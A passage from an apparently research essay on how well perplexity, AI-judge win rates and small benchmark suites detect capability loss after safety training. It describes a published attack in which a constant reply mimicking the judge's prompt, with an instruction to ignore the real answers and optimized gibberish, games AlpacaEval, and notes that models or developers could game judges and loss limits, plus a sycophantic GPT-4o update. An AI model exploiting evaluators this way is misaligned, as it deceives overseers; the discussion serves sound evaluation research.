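Steering could plausibly damage skills without damaging prose. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, explain that a network may store more concepts than its activations have dimensions, in which case the directions for different concepts must overlap, and pushing on one can disturb others. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured such overlaps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their steering directions for four values in climate debates, such as social justice and factual accuracy, had cosine similarities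 of 0.70 to 0.85 (1 would mean identical directions). Pushing on one value therefore pushes the activations at least 70% as far along each of the others, which need not make the model's sentences ungrammatical.

These were values, though, and a refusal direction might overlap much less with a skill like arithmetic. Pan and colleagues also write that existing steering work never measures behavior other than the target, but *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* tested mathematics and found most of its loss there. An experiment would have to report both fluency and accuracy at each steering strength to show that fluency conceals a loss of skill.

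### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

Perplexity is still related to capability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure of progress in AI. He argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of text. He suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

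OpenAI measured its models' perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From the first of these models to the last, log perplexity fell by only 0.23, which is a fall in perplexity of about 20%. On that scale, the increase of 0.02 in the earlier arithmetic would undo a quarter of the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the texts are different, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a 2% rise in perplexity.

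Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

- Pretraining loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score too, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
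- Developers could game it, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend.

Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

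Other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models whose base models have equal perplexity, capability has still risen about half as fast as at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists progress outside pretraining among four limits that Pachocki himself acknowledges.

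This is the most important objection for safety training. The proposed measure, pretraining loss, applies to the base model before any safety training, so it would be the same however much damage the later training did. If reinforcement learning can add as much reasoning ability as separates o1 from GPT-4o, a change in later training could presumably remove a good deal of ability without affecting the pretraining loss.

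Mowshowitz also objects that perplexity scores from different model families are hard to compare, because the models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Measuring one model's perplexity before and after safety training solves this problem, because both versions use the same tokens and a researcher can compare them token by token on the same text.

Perplexity works across base models because pretraining improves many abilities together, so an average over all kinds of text is a fair summary of them. That reason no longer applies after safety training or unlearning, which can affect one subject and leave the rest alone. They can also change how a model writes without making it less able. Larsen and colleagues remark that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary English would be enormous,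 because it would give almost no probability to words like "zero" and "size".

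## Chat scores and win rates from AI judges

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it can't show whether the model's own answers are good. To evaluate those answers, researchers often have another language model, called an AI judge, grade them or pick the better of two.

### How the scores come about

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations with two user requests each. Ten conversations fall in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, originally GPT-4, grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 grades.

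AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn requests. For each one, the judge sees the tested model's answer next to a fixed reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge must choose the output that is best "from a human perspective", according to the instructions reprinted in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It must reply with only a single letter, so it can't write out a calculation first. The score is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, averaged over all 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo would score 50% against itself.

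Arena-Hard uses 500 harder requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. An AI judge first writes its own answer to each request, then compares the tested model's answer with an older GPT-4's on a five-point scale. It makes the comparison twice, switching the order of the two answers.

Early judges strongly favored long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, gave GPT-4 Turbo different instructions about length. Its win rate was 50% with no instruction, 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked for concise answers. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

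P(win) = logistic( model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + request-difficulty term )

Here φ is the strength of the length effect for the tested model. The correction sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted probabilities to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length. After the correction, the same three instructions gave win rates between 41.9% and 51.6%.

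The concise instruction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 27 points, from 50% to 23%, without changing its weights. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also lost 27 points on AlpacaEval after DPO-Mix training, but its fall from 96% to 69% required a bigger change in the answers than GPT-4 Turbo's did.

Length control could also hide a real loss. Dubois and colleagues recognized that a developer might deliberately shorten a model's answers to requests it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the defeats to length and remove them from the score. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ to discourage this. A safety-trained model that answers difficult requests with one-line refusals would produce the same pattern by accident, and the penalty may not fully prevent the regression from removing some of those defeats.

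### Comparing through a third model or directly

There are two ways to use a judge to compare a model before and after safety training. One is to run AlpacaEval on each version, where the judge compares its answers only with the reference model's, and subtract the win rates. The other is to show the judge the two versions' answers side by side.

Comparing two versions through a third model wastes many prompts, because a prompt on which both versions beat the reference reveals little about which is better. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 reference models on Arena-Hard 2.0, a newer version with 750 prompts. On average, 39% to 55% of the prompts failed to distinguish between two models, depending on the reference. The strongest model, o3, was the worst reference because it beat every other model on about 500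 of the prompts.

They also calculated that a researcher needs 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of such prompts. That means 1,012 to 1,372 prompts in total, more than either AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard 2.0 contains.

A weak reference model also makes a decline in answer quality hard to detect. In the *SafeSteer* experiments, the baseline model beat the older reference model on about 96% of AlpacaEval prompts. A safety-trained version could give somewhat worse answers to most of those prompts and still win nearly as often.

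Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison whenever there is a natural baseline, and safety training always has one, the model before training. Direct comparison also avoids inferring a preference between two models from their results against a third. That inference can fail because a judge can prefer A to B and B to C but still prefer C to A. But a direct win rate of 50% shows only that the judge's preferences balance out, since the trained model could be better on half the prompts and worse on the other half.

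### Sampling error and judge noise

Suppose a judge compares the two versions directly on 805 prompts and each version wins half. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or 1.76 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the result is compatible with a true win rate of 53% for the baseline. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 9,600 prompts. Subtracting two separate win rates near 50% is less precise, with an interval of about 4.9 points either way if the errors are independent. Using the same prompts for both should narrow that interval.

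The error that AlpacaEval prints beside a length-controlled score can make the score look more precise than it is. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports a standard error of 1.76 points for one model's raw win rate, but at most 0.26 for the length-controlled rates. The smaller number measures how well the regression fits, not how much the score would change with a different set of prompts. The paper rightly doesn't use it to compare models.

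AI judges can also change their verdicts when they assess the same answers again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) stored the answers of ten models and had each judge assess them ten times, using the setting that should make its output most repeatable. On AlpacaEval, two runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 5.3% of verdicts. Only 13.5% of verdicts ever changed, but on those, two runs disagreed about 39% of the time. The amount of noise depended heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7% of its AlpacaEval verdicts.

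These changes mostly cancelled out in the totals. No model went from beating the reference overall to losing to it, or the reverse, under any judge. But four to six of the nine gaps between neighboring models in Gemini's rankings were too small to be statistically reliable. Ayyagari traced this mainly to the limited number of prompts, so adding prompts would help much more than rerunning the judge.

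Changing the judge affects results more than rerunning the same judge does. Of 15 orderings that Ayyagari expected in advance, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in every rerun with Gemini but only 8 held with every judge. On MT-Bench, Gemini gave the ten models an average grade of 9.58, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same judge for both versions. With a judge that grades as high as Gemini, strong models also score so close to MT-Bench's maximum that a moderate difference in quality might barely show.

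The order of the answers can also sway a judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Two versions of one model may well write answers that are just as similar. Randomizing the order stops this bias from favoring one version, but the verdicts that depend on order then split evenly and pull the win rate toward 50%. If the baseline has the better answer 60% of the time and order decides 30% of the verdicts, its measured win rate will be only 57%, which makes it easier to claim that nothing changed.

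### Style and substance in older judges

A little chat training can raise the grades a model gets from an AI judge far more than it raises the model's knowledge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues report that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a plain pretrained model, on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench grade from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, only from 35.2 to 37.3. Alpaca-13B scored higher than the fine-tuned LLaMA on MMLU (48.1) but lower on MT-Bench (4.53). The grades clearly didn't track knowledge, though some of LLaMA's gain was surely real, since plain pretrained models are poor at following requests.

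Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They ran Arena-Hard on a set of models that were mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and asked the judge to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness and to give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This alone doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts, since a favorable overall verdict may have raised the style rating. The results are also dated, because the judges are several generations old.

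Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. They damaged the best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, lowered it by 96%.

Feuer and colleagues also assembled 19 existing benchmarks with known correct answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They tested three fine-tuned models before and after preference training with DPO. The table shows how the scores changed, in points.

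| Starting model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The losses of knowledge are hard to explain by chance, while the changes in instruction following are well within the noise. All three models scored higher on Arena-Hard, so someone who ran only that benchmark would have reported that they improved.

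Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 between Arena-Hard and two large collections of fixed-answer tests. Their conclusion that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following is therefore a little too strong. The before-and-after results show that a judge's score can rise while knowledge falls, but they come from small models and a general preference dataset, so they don't show that safety training has the same effect.

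In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "model" that gave the same useless reply to every request. Replies that used ordinary flattery of the judge had win rates below 1%. They then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own form. It contained an instruction to ignore the real answers, a fake request to output nothing, and two empty answers. With an added string of optimized gibberish, this reply reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

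The constant reply was a deliberate attack, and ordinary safety training is very unlikely to produce one like it by accident. It is a better warning about training that rewards a model for pleasing an AI judge, because the model could find the judge's weaknesses during such training. It also supports the concern about length control. Without the gibberish, the constant reply's win rate was 59.5% before length control and 76.8% after, and Zheng, Pang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the reply being short.

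### Newer judges

Judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. In 2024, the Arena-Hard judge running on GPT-4o scored 56.57%, not much better than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the same kind of pairs. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%. A current judge would therefore probably penalize factual errors more than Feuer and colleagues' judges did, at least when it can work out the answer itself. But some researchers still use older judges. For example, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) relies on GPT-4o.

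Current judges also make better use of a supplied correct answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked judges to grade by reference answers that contradicted what the judges believed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by between 8 and 49 points, depending on the questions, while GPT-5's never fell by more than 3.

The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, less than 0.011 for every judge. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on artificially expanded answers and found that three favored the longer version, while Claude favored the shorter one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a measure of bias toward padded answers fell from 0.547 for a very small judge to about 0.13 for stronger ones. Those stronger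 judges still changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Length and order probably matter much less than they did in 2023, but a researcher should check the judge being used.

AI judges can also overlook changes in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit preserved the meaning, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict. They were worst at noticing changes in how confidently a claim was stated, such as the removal of a "may". Judging chat answers is a different task, but the result suggests that a judge can be consistent and still miss changes that should alter its verdict.

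### Why safety training is a hard case

A biased judge can still be useful for comparing two models if the bias affects both equally. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, compared judges with human graders on trivia questions. Even the best judges gave scores up to 5 points away from the human ones, but several judges ranked the models almost exactly as people did. If a judge scores a model 5 points too high both before and after training, subtracting one score from the other removes the error.

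Safety training probably changes the judge's error, because it can make answers politer, longer, shorter or more cautious, and these qualities have biased judges in the past. A model might win more often because its answers are polite and well organized, even if they contain more mistakes, or lose because its answers are curt, even if the model is as capable as before. A judge might penalize an unnecessary warning, but the results from Chen and colleagues suggest that it could also fail to notice when a correct, definite statement becomes a vague one.

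General chat benchmarks also contain few prompts that test any one specialized skill, yet safety training is most likely to do unnoticed damage to skills that its training data never exercised. Suppose that 16 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, or 2%, require a skill that safety training destroys. In a direct comparison with the model before safety training, the trained model would win none of those prompts instead of half, which would lower its overall win rate by only one point. If a more pleasing tone also raised its win rate on the other prompts from 50% to 52%, its overall win rate would be 51%, and it would appear to have improved.

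MT-Bench has the same problem on a smaller scale, with ten conversations each for mathematics and coding. Arena-Hard is better because many of its prompts involve software engineering or difficult reasoning. But hard prompts may not be enough. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from popular non-technical internet forums and found that the ranking of models hardly changed. This suggests their judge responded largely to qualities that don't depend on the subject.

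### What a win rate can support

The best argument for AI judges is that much of what people want from a chat model, such as a travel blog post or a tactful email, has no single correct answer, so multiple-choice tests can't score it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues note that users strongly prefer chat models to the base models they were built from, though the two get nearly the same scores on tests like MMLU. AI judges also agree with people fairly well. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons where neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena's rankings.

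Those figures mostly reflect how easy it is to tell good models from bad ones. Agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to about 70% when two models were closely matched, as the versions of a model before and after safety training usually are. Norman and colleagues found that the newest judges do no better overall on MT-Bench. The best still agree with people on about 85% of comparisons, excluding those that people called ties.

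An AI judge's agreement with people is also limited evidence of capability, because people respond to style too. Chen and colleagues found that a rule using only surface features of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being sycophantic, although users who tried it had liked it.

A win rate is good evidence about some things that benchmarks miss, such as the change in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers after DPO-Mix training. Judges should also notice if a model starts refusing ordinary requests or giving curt answers, since they read the whole reply. If a researcher compares both versions directly on 805 everyday prompts, in both orders, and gets a win rate near 50%, they can reasonably claim that the judge had no large overall preference for the baseline's answers to such requests. To claim that the model is still as good at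 advanced chemistry or long programming tasks, they would need prompts on those subjects and a way to check the answers.

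## Small benchmark suites and what their averages hide

Benchmarks with fixed answers, such as MMLU, avoid the problems of AI judges because a program can check each answer against a key. But a benchmark score is an average, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Many of these tests also have too few questions to show that a loss is small.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before safety training and 70 right afterwards. They could be the same 70 questions. Or the model could have lost 12 of them and picked up 12 others. Only a question-by-question comparison can tell these cases apart, and it yields four numbers:

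- Forgetting is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, here 12%.
- Gain is the share that go from wrong to right, also 12%.
- The flip rate is forgetting plus gain, or 24%.
- The net change is gain minus forgetting, or zero.

A paper that gives only the two scores reports the net change and leaves out the rest.

Whether the hidden losses matter depends on what the test measures. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that one piece of knowledge can't replace another. A model that has forgotten one US president will get questions about him wrong, even if it knows the others. The average is a better summary of a skill like school arithmetic, because the problems are interchangeable samples of the same ability. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, while GSM8K mostly tests skill.

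Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting and gain (which they call backward transfer) in nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with spikes in culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Training pretrained models to reason step by step produced large gains in mathematics and logic, but moderate forgetting of knowledge and large forgetting of culture. An average over these subjects could easily show an improvement despite the forgetting.

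These were general training methods, so the results are little help in estimating how much safety training makes a model forget. Harmon and colleagues also point out that a model may still be able to give a "forgotten" answer when prompted differently, and that many of the gains probably come from better use of knowledge the model already had.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some flips are just luck. A model that guesses right before training and wrong afterwards has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues estimate how much forgetting luck alone would produce and subtract it. They assume that the model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. A guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so a model with accuracy a has a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of lucky right answers. They multiply this by the share of questions that the model gets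 wrong afterwards:

chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Their example is a model that drops from 80% to 70% on a test with four options per question. They take raw forgetting to be 10%, which is right if there were no gains. The formula gives 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02, so the corrected forgetting is 8%. They write "about 6%", which doesn't follow from the printed formula.

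The same calculation for gain also gives 2%. The correction therefore lowers forgetting and gain by the same amount and doesn't affect the net change, except when it would push one of them below zero.

The formula probably subtracts too little, because it gives a question that the model guessed right the same chance of going wrong later as any other question. But if the model guesses again, it will be wrong three times in four. Under the assumptions above, an unchanged model that scores 80% can answer 73.3% of the questions without guessing, and it guesses afresh each time on the other 26.7%. A quarter of those guesses are right the first time, and three quarters of these are wrong the second time, so 5% of all questions go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so this unchanged model would appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the test.

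### Flips in compressed models

The best measurements of flips come from research on compression. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the flip rate for compressed models. They found that models with almost the same accuracy as the originals had changed many individual answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The compressed models also did significantly worse on the open-ended conversations of MT-Bench, a real change in quality that was not visible in their accuracy.

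Singh then looked for flips in public records of question-by-question results. The records allowed 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test or part of a test. The median flip rate was 12.0%, which was 5.4 times the median net change of 2.2 points, ignoring its direction. (Calculating the ratio separately for each comparison where the score changed gives a median of 3.9.) The two models had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those their results still differed on individual questions.

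Both models in the most extreme of these pairs got 85 questions right on a 198-question geography test from MMLU, but only 51 of those questions were the same for both. Singh warns that this was an early and rather crude compression, and that exact ties are more likely by chance on a short test.

The ratio of flip rate to net change depends on the length of the test, so a safety researcher can't estimate the flip rate by multiplying a net change by 5.4. MMLU supplies 1,311 of the comparisons, and Singh's records split it into its 57 subjects, which average about 246 questions each. On a test of that length, a flip rate of 12% would typically produce a net change of about 1.5 points by chance, even if compression did no harm on balance. A test ten times as long would have about the same flip rate but a much smaller net change from chance, so the ratio would be higher.

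Singh also compared compressed models with each other, which resembles comparing two safety methods. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each made with a different method, differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K problems but gave different results on 17.7% of them. Both compression methods depend on a random sample of text, and when Singh changed the sample, their ranking reversed in five of eight combinations of model and test. Safety training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a ranking of two similar safety methods from one training run each could be just as unstable.

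### How often a model disagrees with itself

A flip doesn't prove that training changed anything. Most models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can also give different answers to the same question. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines a test whose questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always gets right. Two runs of the same model on that test would disagree on a third of the questions on average.

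Researchers therefore need a noise floor, the flip rate they get without any training. Switching off the randomness lowers the floor but may not bring it to zero. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland on models that make simple decisions. The two researchers counted the flips caused by restarting the model, changing the software that runs it or processing questions in different batches, and reported only the flips from compression that exceeded that number.

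Small changes in how a researcher asks the questions can cause many more flips. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions without changing their meaning and tested 13 models with randomness switched off. Accuracy typically moved by between 0 and 5 points, but the grade changed for up to 23% of questions. On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by half a point while 16% of its grades changed. (On the factual tests, some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, so the flip rate between right and wrong was lower.)

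Singh found something similar with one small unchanged model and 400 MMLU questions. Turning off the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, raised the score by 4.5 points and flipped 21.0% of the questions. Ten compressed versions of the model flipped an average of 19.9%.

The noise floor also depends on the model. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordered the answer options for 41 models on 12 benchmarks and counted how often a model switched to a different option. This is a different kind of flip rate, because it includes switches from one wrong option to another. More accurate models switched much less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95. A noise floor measured on a weak model would therefore be too high for a strong one.

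These results are a good reason not to treat a raw flip rate as damage, but they don't establish 20% as the right floor for safety training. A before-and-after comparison uses the same wording, option order and formatting for both versions, so the floor should be the flip rate from a second run of the baseline model under those same conditions. If that run shows 5% forgetting and 5% gain, and the safety-trained model shows 10% forgetting and 6% gain, the excess is 5 points of forgetting and 1 point of gain. Attributing that excess to the safety content rather than to training in general would also require a matched control.

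Rewording the questions still helps judge how serious a loss is. Losing an answer matters less if the baseline model got it right in only one of five wordings than if it got it right in all five.

### Why finding no significant difference is not enough

Flips also determine how precisely a test can measure the net change. If two models take the same n questions, the standard error of the net change is

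standard error = √((flip rate − net change²)/n)

This paired comparison is more precise than treating the two scores as independent samples, because questions on which the models agree add nothing to the error. On HumanEval, where the *SafeSteer* model solved two problems fewer than its baseline, the independent-samples interval ran from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 5. If the *SafeSteer* model had failed five problems that the baseline solved, and solved three that the baseline failed, the paired interval would run from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.2. Calculating the actual paired interval requires knowing which problems each model solved.

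Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason, and also warns about questions that come in groups. MGSM, which *ACTR* used in five languages, consists of the same 250 problems translated into each language. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Thai too, so five translations of a problem provide less evidence than five separate problems. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, accounting for this grouping nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

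A significance test based on the standard error starts by assuming no change and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small test may not find such evidence even when there was a real change, yet researchers often treat a non-significant result as a sign that nothing happened. Suppose that safety training lowers a model's true accuracy by 5 points and flips 14% of its answers. A researcher would miss the loss about half the time with 200 questions, and nearly three times in four with 100. A researcher who counts "no significant difference" as success is therefore more likely to succeed with a shorter test.

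A large loss can go undetected. Miller works out an example with 198 questions, one answer per question and plausible assumptions about question difficulty. The smallest difference that a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting is 13.2 points. Averaging ten answers per question reduces this to 7.5 points.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first declares a margin m, the largest change that would be negligible, and then runs two one-sided tests:

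1. The first test assumes that the model lost at least m points and looks for evidence that the loss was smaller.
2. The second assumes that it gained at least m points and looks for evidence that the gain was smaller.

If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can say that the change is smaller than m in either direction. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval (the observed change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) and checks that all of it lies between −m and +m. With this method, a short benchmark makes success harder because it widens the interval.

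Singh applied this test, with a margin of 2 points, to the 1,707 comparisons. Only 7% showed equivalence, while 23% showed a significant difference. A few showed both, because a difference can be significant and still smaller than the margin. In the remaining 71%, the benchmark was too short to show either.

### How many questions are enough

The number of questions needed follows from the standard error. To rule out a loss of m points, the observed change has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above −m. If training truly changed nothing, the observed change will be no lower than −0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. The margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors wide, which gives

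n = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate) / m²

On MMLU, the median flip rate in Singh's data was 14%. With a margin of 2 points, n is 6.18 × 0.14 / 0.02², or 2,164 questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples would require 7,727. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the requirement from 2,164 to 8,656.

With 2,164 questions, a model with no true change has an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, but only about a 60% chance of passing both, as the equivalence test requires. Singh gives 80% as the chance of passing the equivalence test, which would take about 2,998 questions. But 2,164 is enough for a researcher who only wants to show that safety training didn't lower a model's MMLU score, because they can skip the test for gains.

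The formula also assumes that the true change is zero. If safety training lowers the model's true score by 1 point, only 1 point remains before the 2-point margin, and the researcher again needs more than 8,000 questions.

The table applies the formula to five common tests, using Singh's median flip rates. The last column gives the smallest margin at which each full test would have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of that size.

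| Test | Median flip rate | Questions needed for a 2-point margin | Questions in the test | Smallest margin supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 14,042 | 0.8 points |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,319 | 1.9 points |
| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,267 | 2.1 points |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 541 | 2.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.8% | 749 | 198 | 3.9 points |

IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about its answer, such as a word limit. GPQA-Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions, and its flip rate here comes from the larger GPQA collection. Neither test has enough questions to support a 2-point margin. MMLU has more than enough, but only for its overall average. An MMLU subject with 246 questions could support a margin of about 6 points. If a model's score on that subject fell by 40 points, its overall MMLU score would fall by only 0.7 points.

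All of these flip rates come from compression, and some may be poor guides even there. Singh concludes from GPQA's low flip rate that the number of questions needed depends on how much the answers change, not on how hard the test is. The formula does work that way, but the comparison between GPQA and MMLU isn't fair. Singh used 1,398 comparisons from older compressions by hobbyists and 309 from newer ones by a single company, and the older compressions caused nearly three times as many flips. The comparisons for MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande and two similar tests add up to exactly 1,398, and those for GPQA, IFEval and the other four add up to exactly 309. GPQA's flip rate is therefore probably low partly because only the more gently compressed models were tested on it. IFEval's rate also rests on just eight comparisons.

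Safety training could flip many more answers than compression does, or fewer, so researchers have to measure that rate on their own models before deciding how many questions they need. One recent experiment suggests that a rate of 5.2% is much too low for IFEval.

### A capability check that nearly everything could pass

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test safety training methods. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and trying to raise its score on several safety benchmarks. The best methods substantially reduced all ten problems, and the abstract describes them as "largely preserving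 general capability".

The evidence for that description comes from an automatic check that every method had to pass. The check used the same 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval for every model. It disqualified a method if, on any of the three tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score fell entirely below the baseline model's interval.

This rule allows large losses. If the baseline model scores 70% on the 200 IFEval questions, its interval runs from about 64% to 76%. A trained model's interval would fall entirely below that only if the model scored about 57% or less. Chen and colleagues calculate that a method passed unless a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The table shows the results for the method they reported for each problem.

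| Test | Questions | Results for the ten reported methods |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | Flat or higher in eight |
| GSM8K | 200 | Flat or higher in seven; down 10.0 points for reward hacking and 5.0 for social bias |
| IFEval | 200 | Lower in all ten; down 9.5 to 12.0 points in five |

Every drop passed. The five large IFEval drops occurred in the methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination.

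The gate missed these drops partly because it checked whether two intervals overlapped, which they can do even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. An ordinary significance test on two independent samples would have had a threshold about 30% lower, at roughly 8 to 9 points, and would probably have flagged all five drops.

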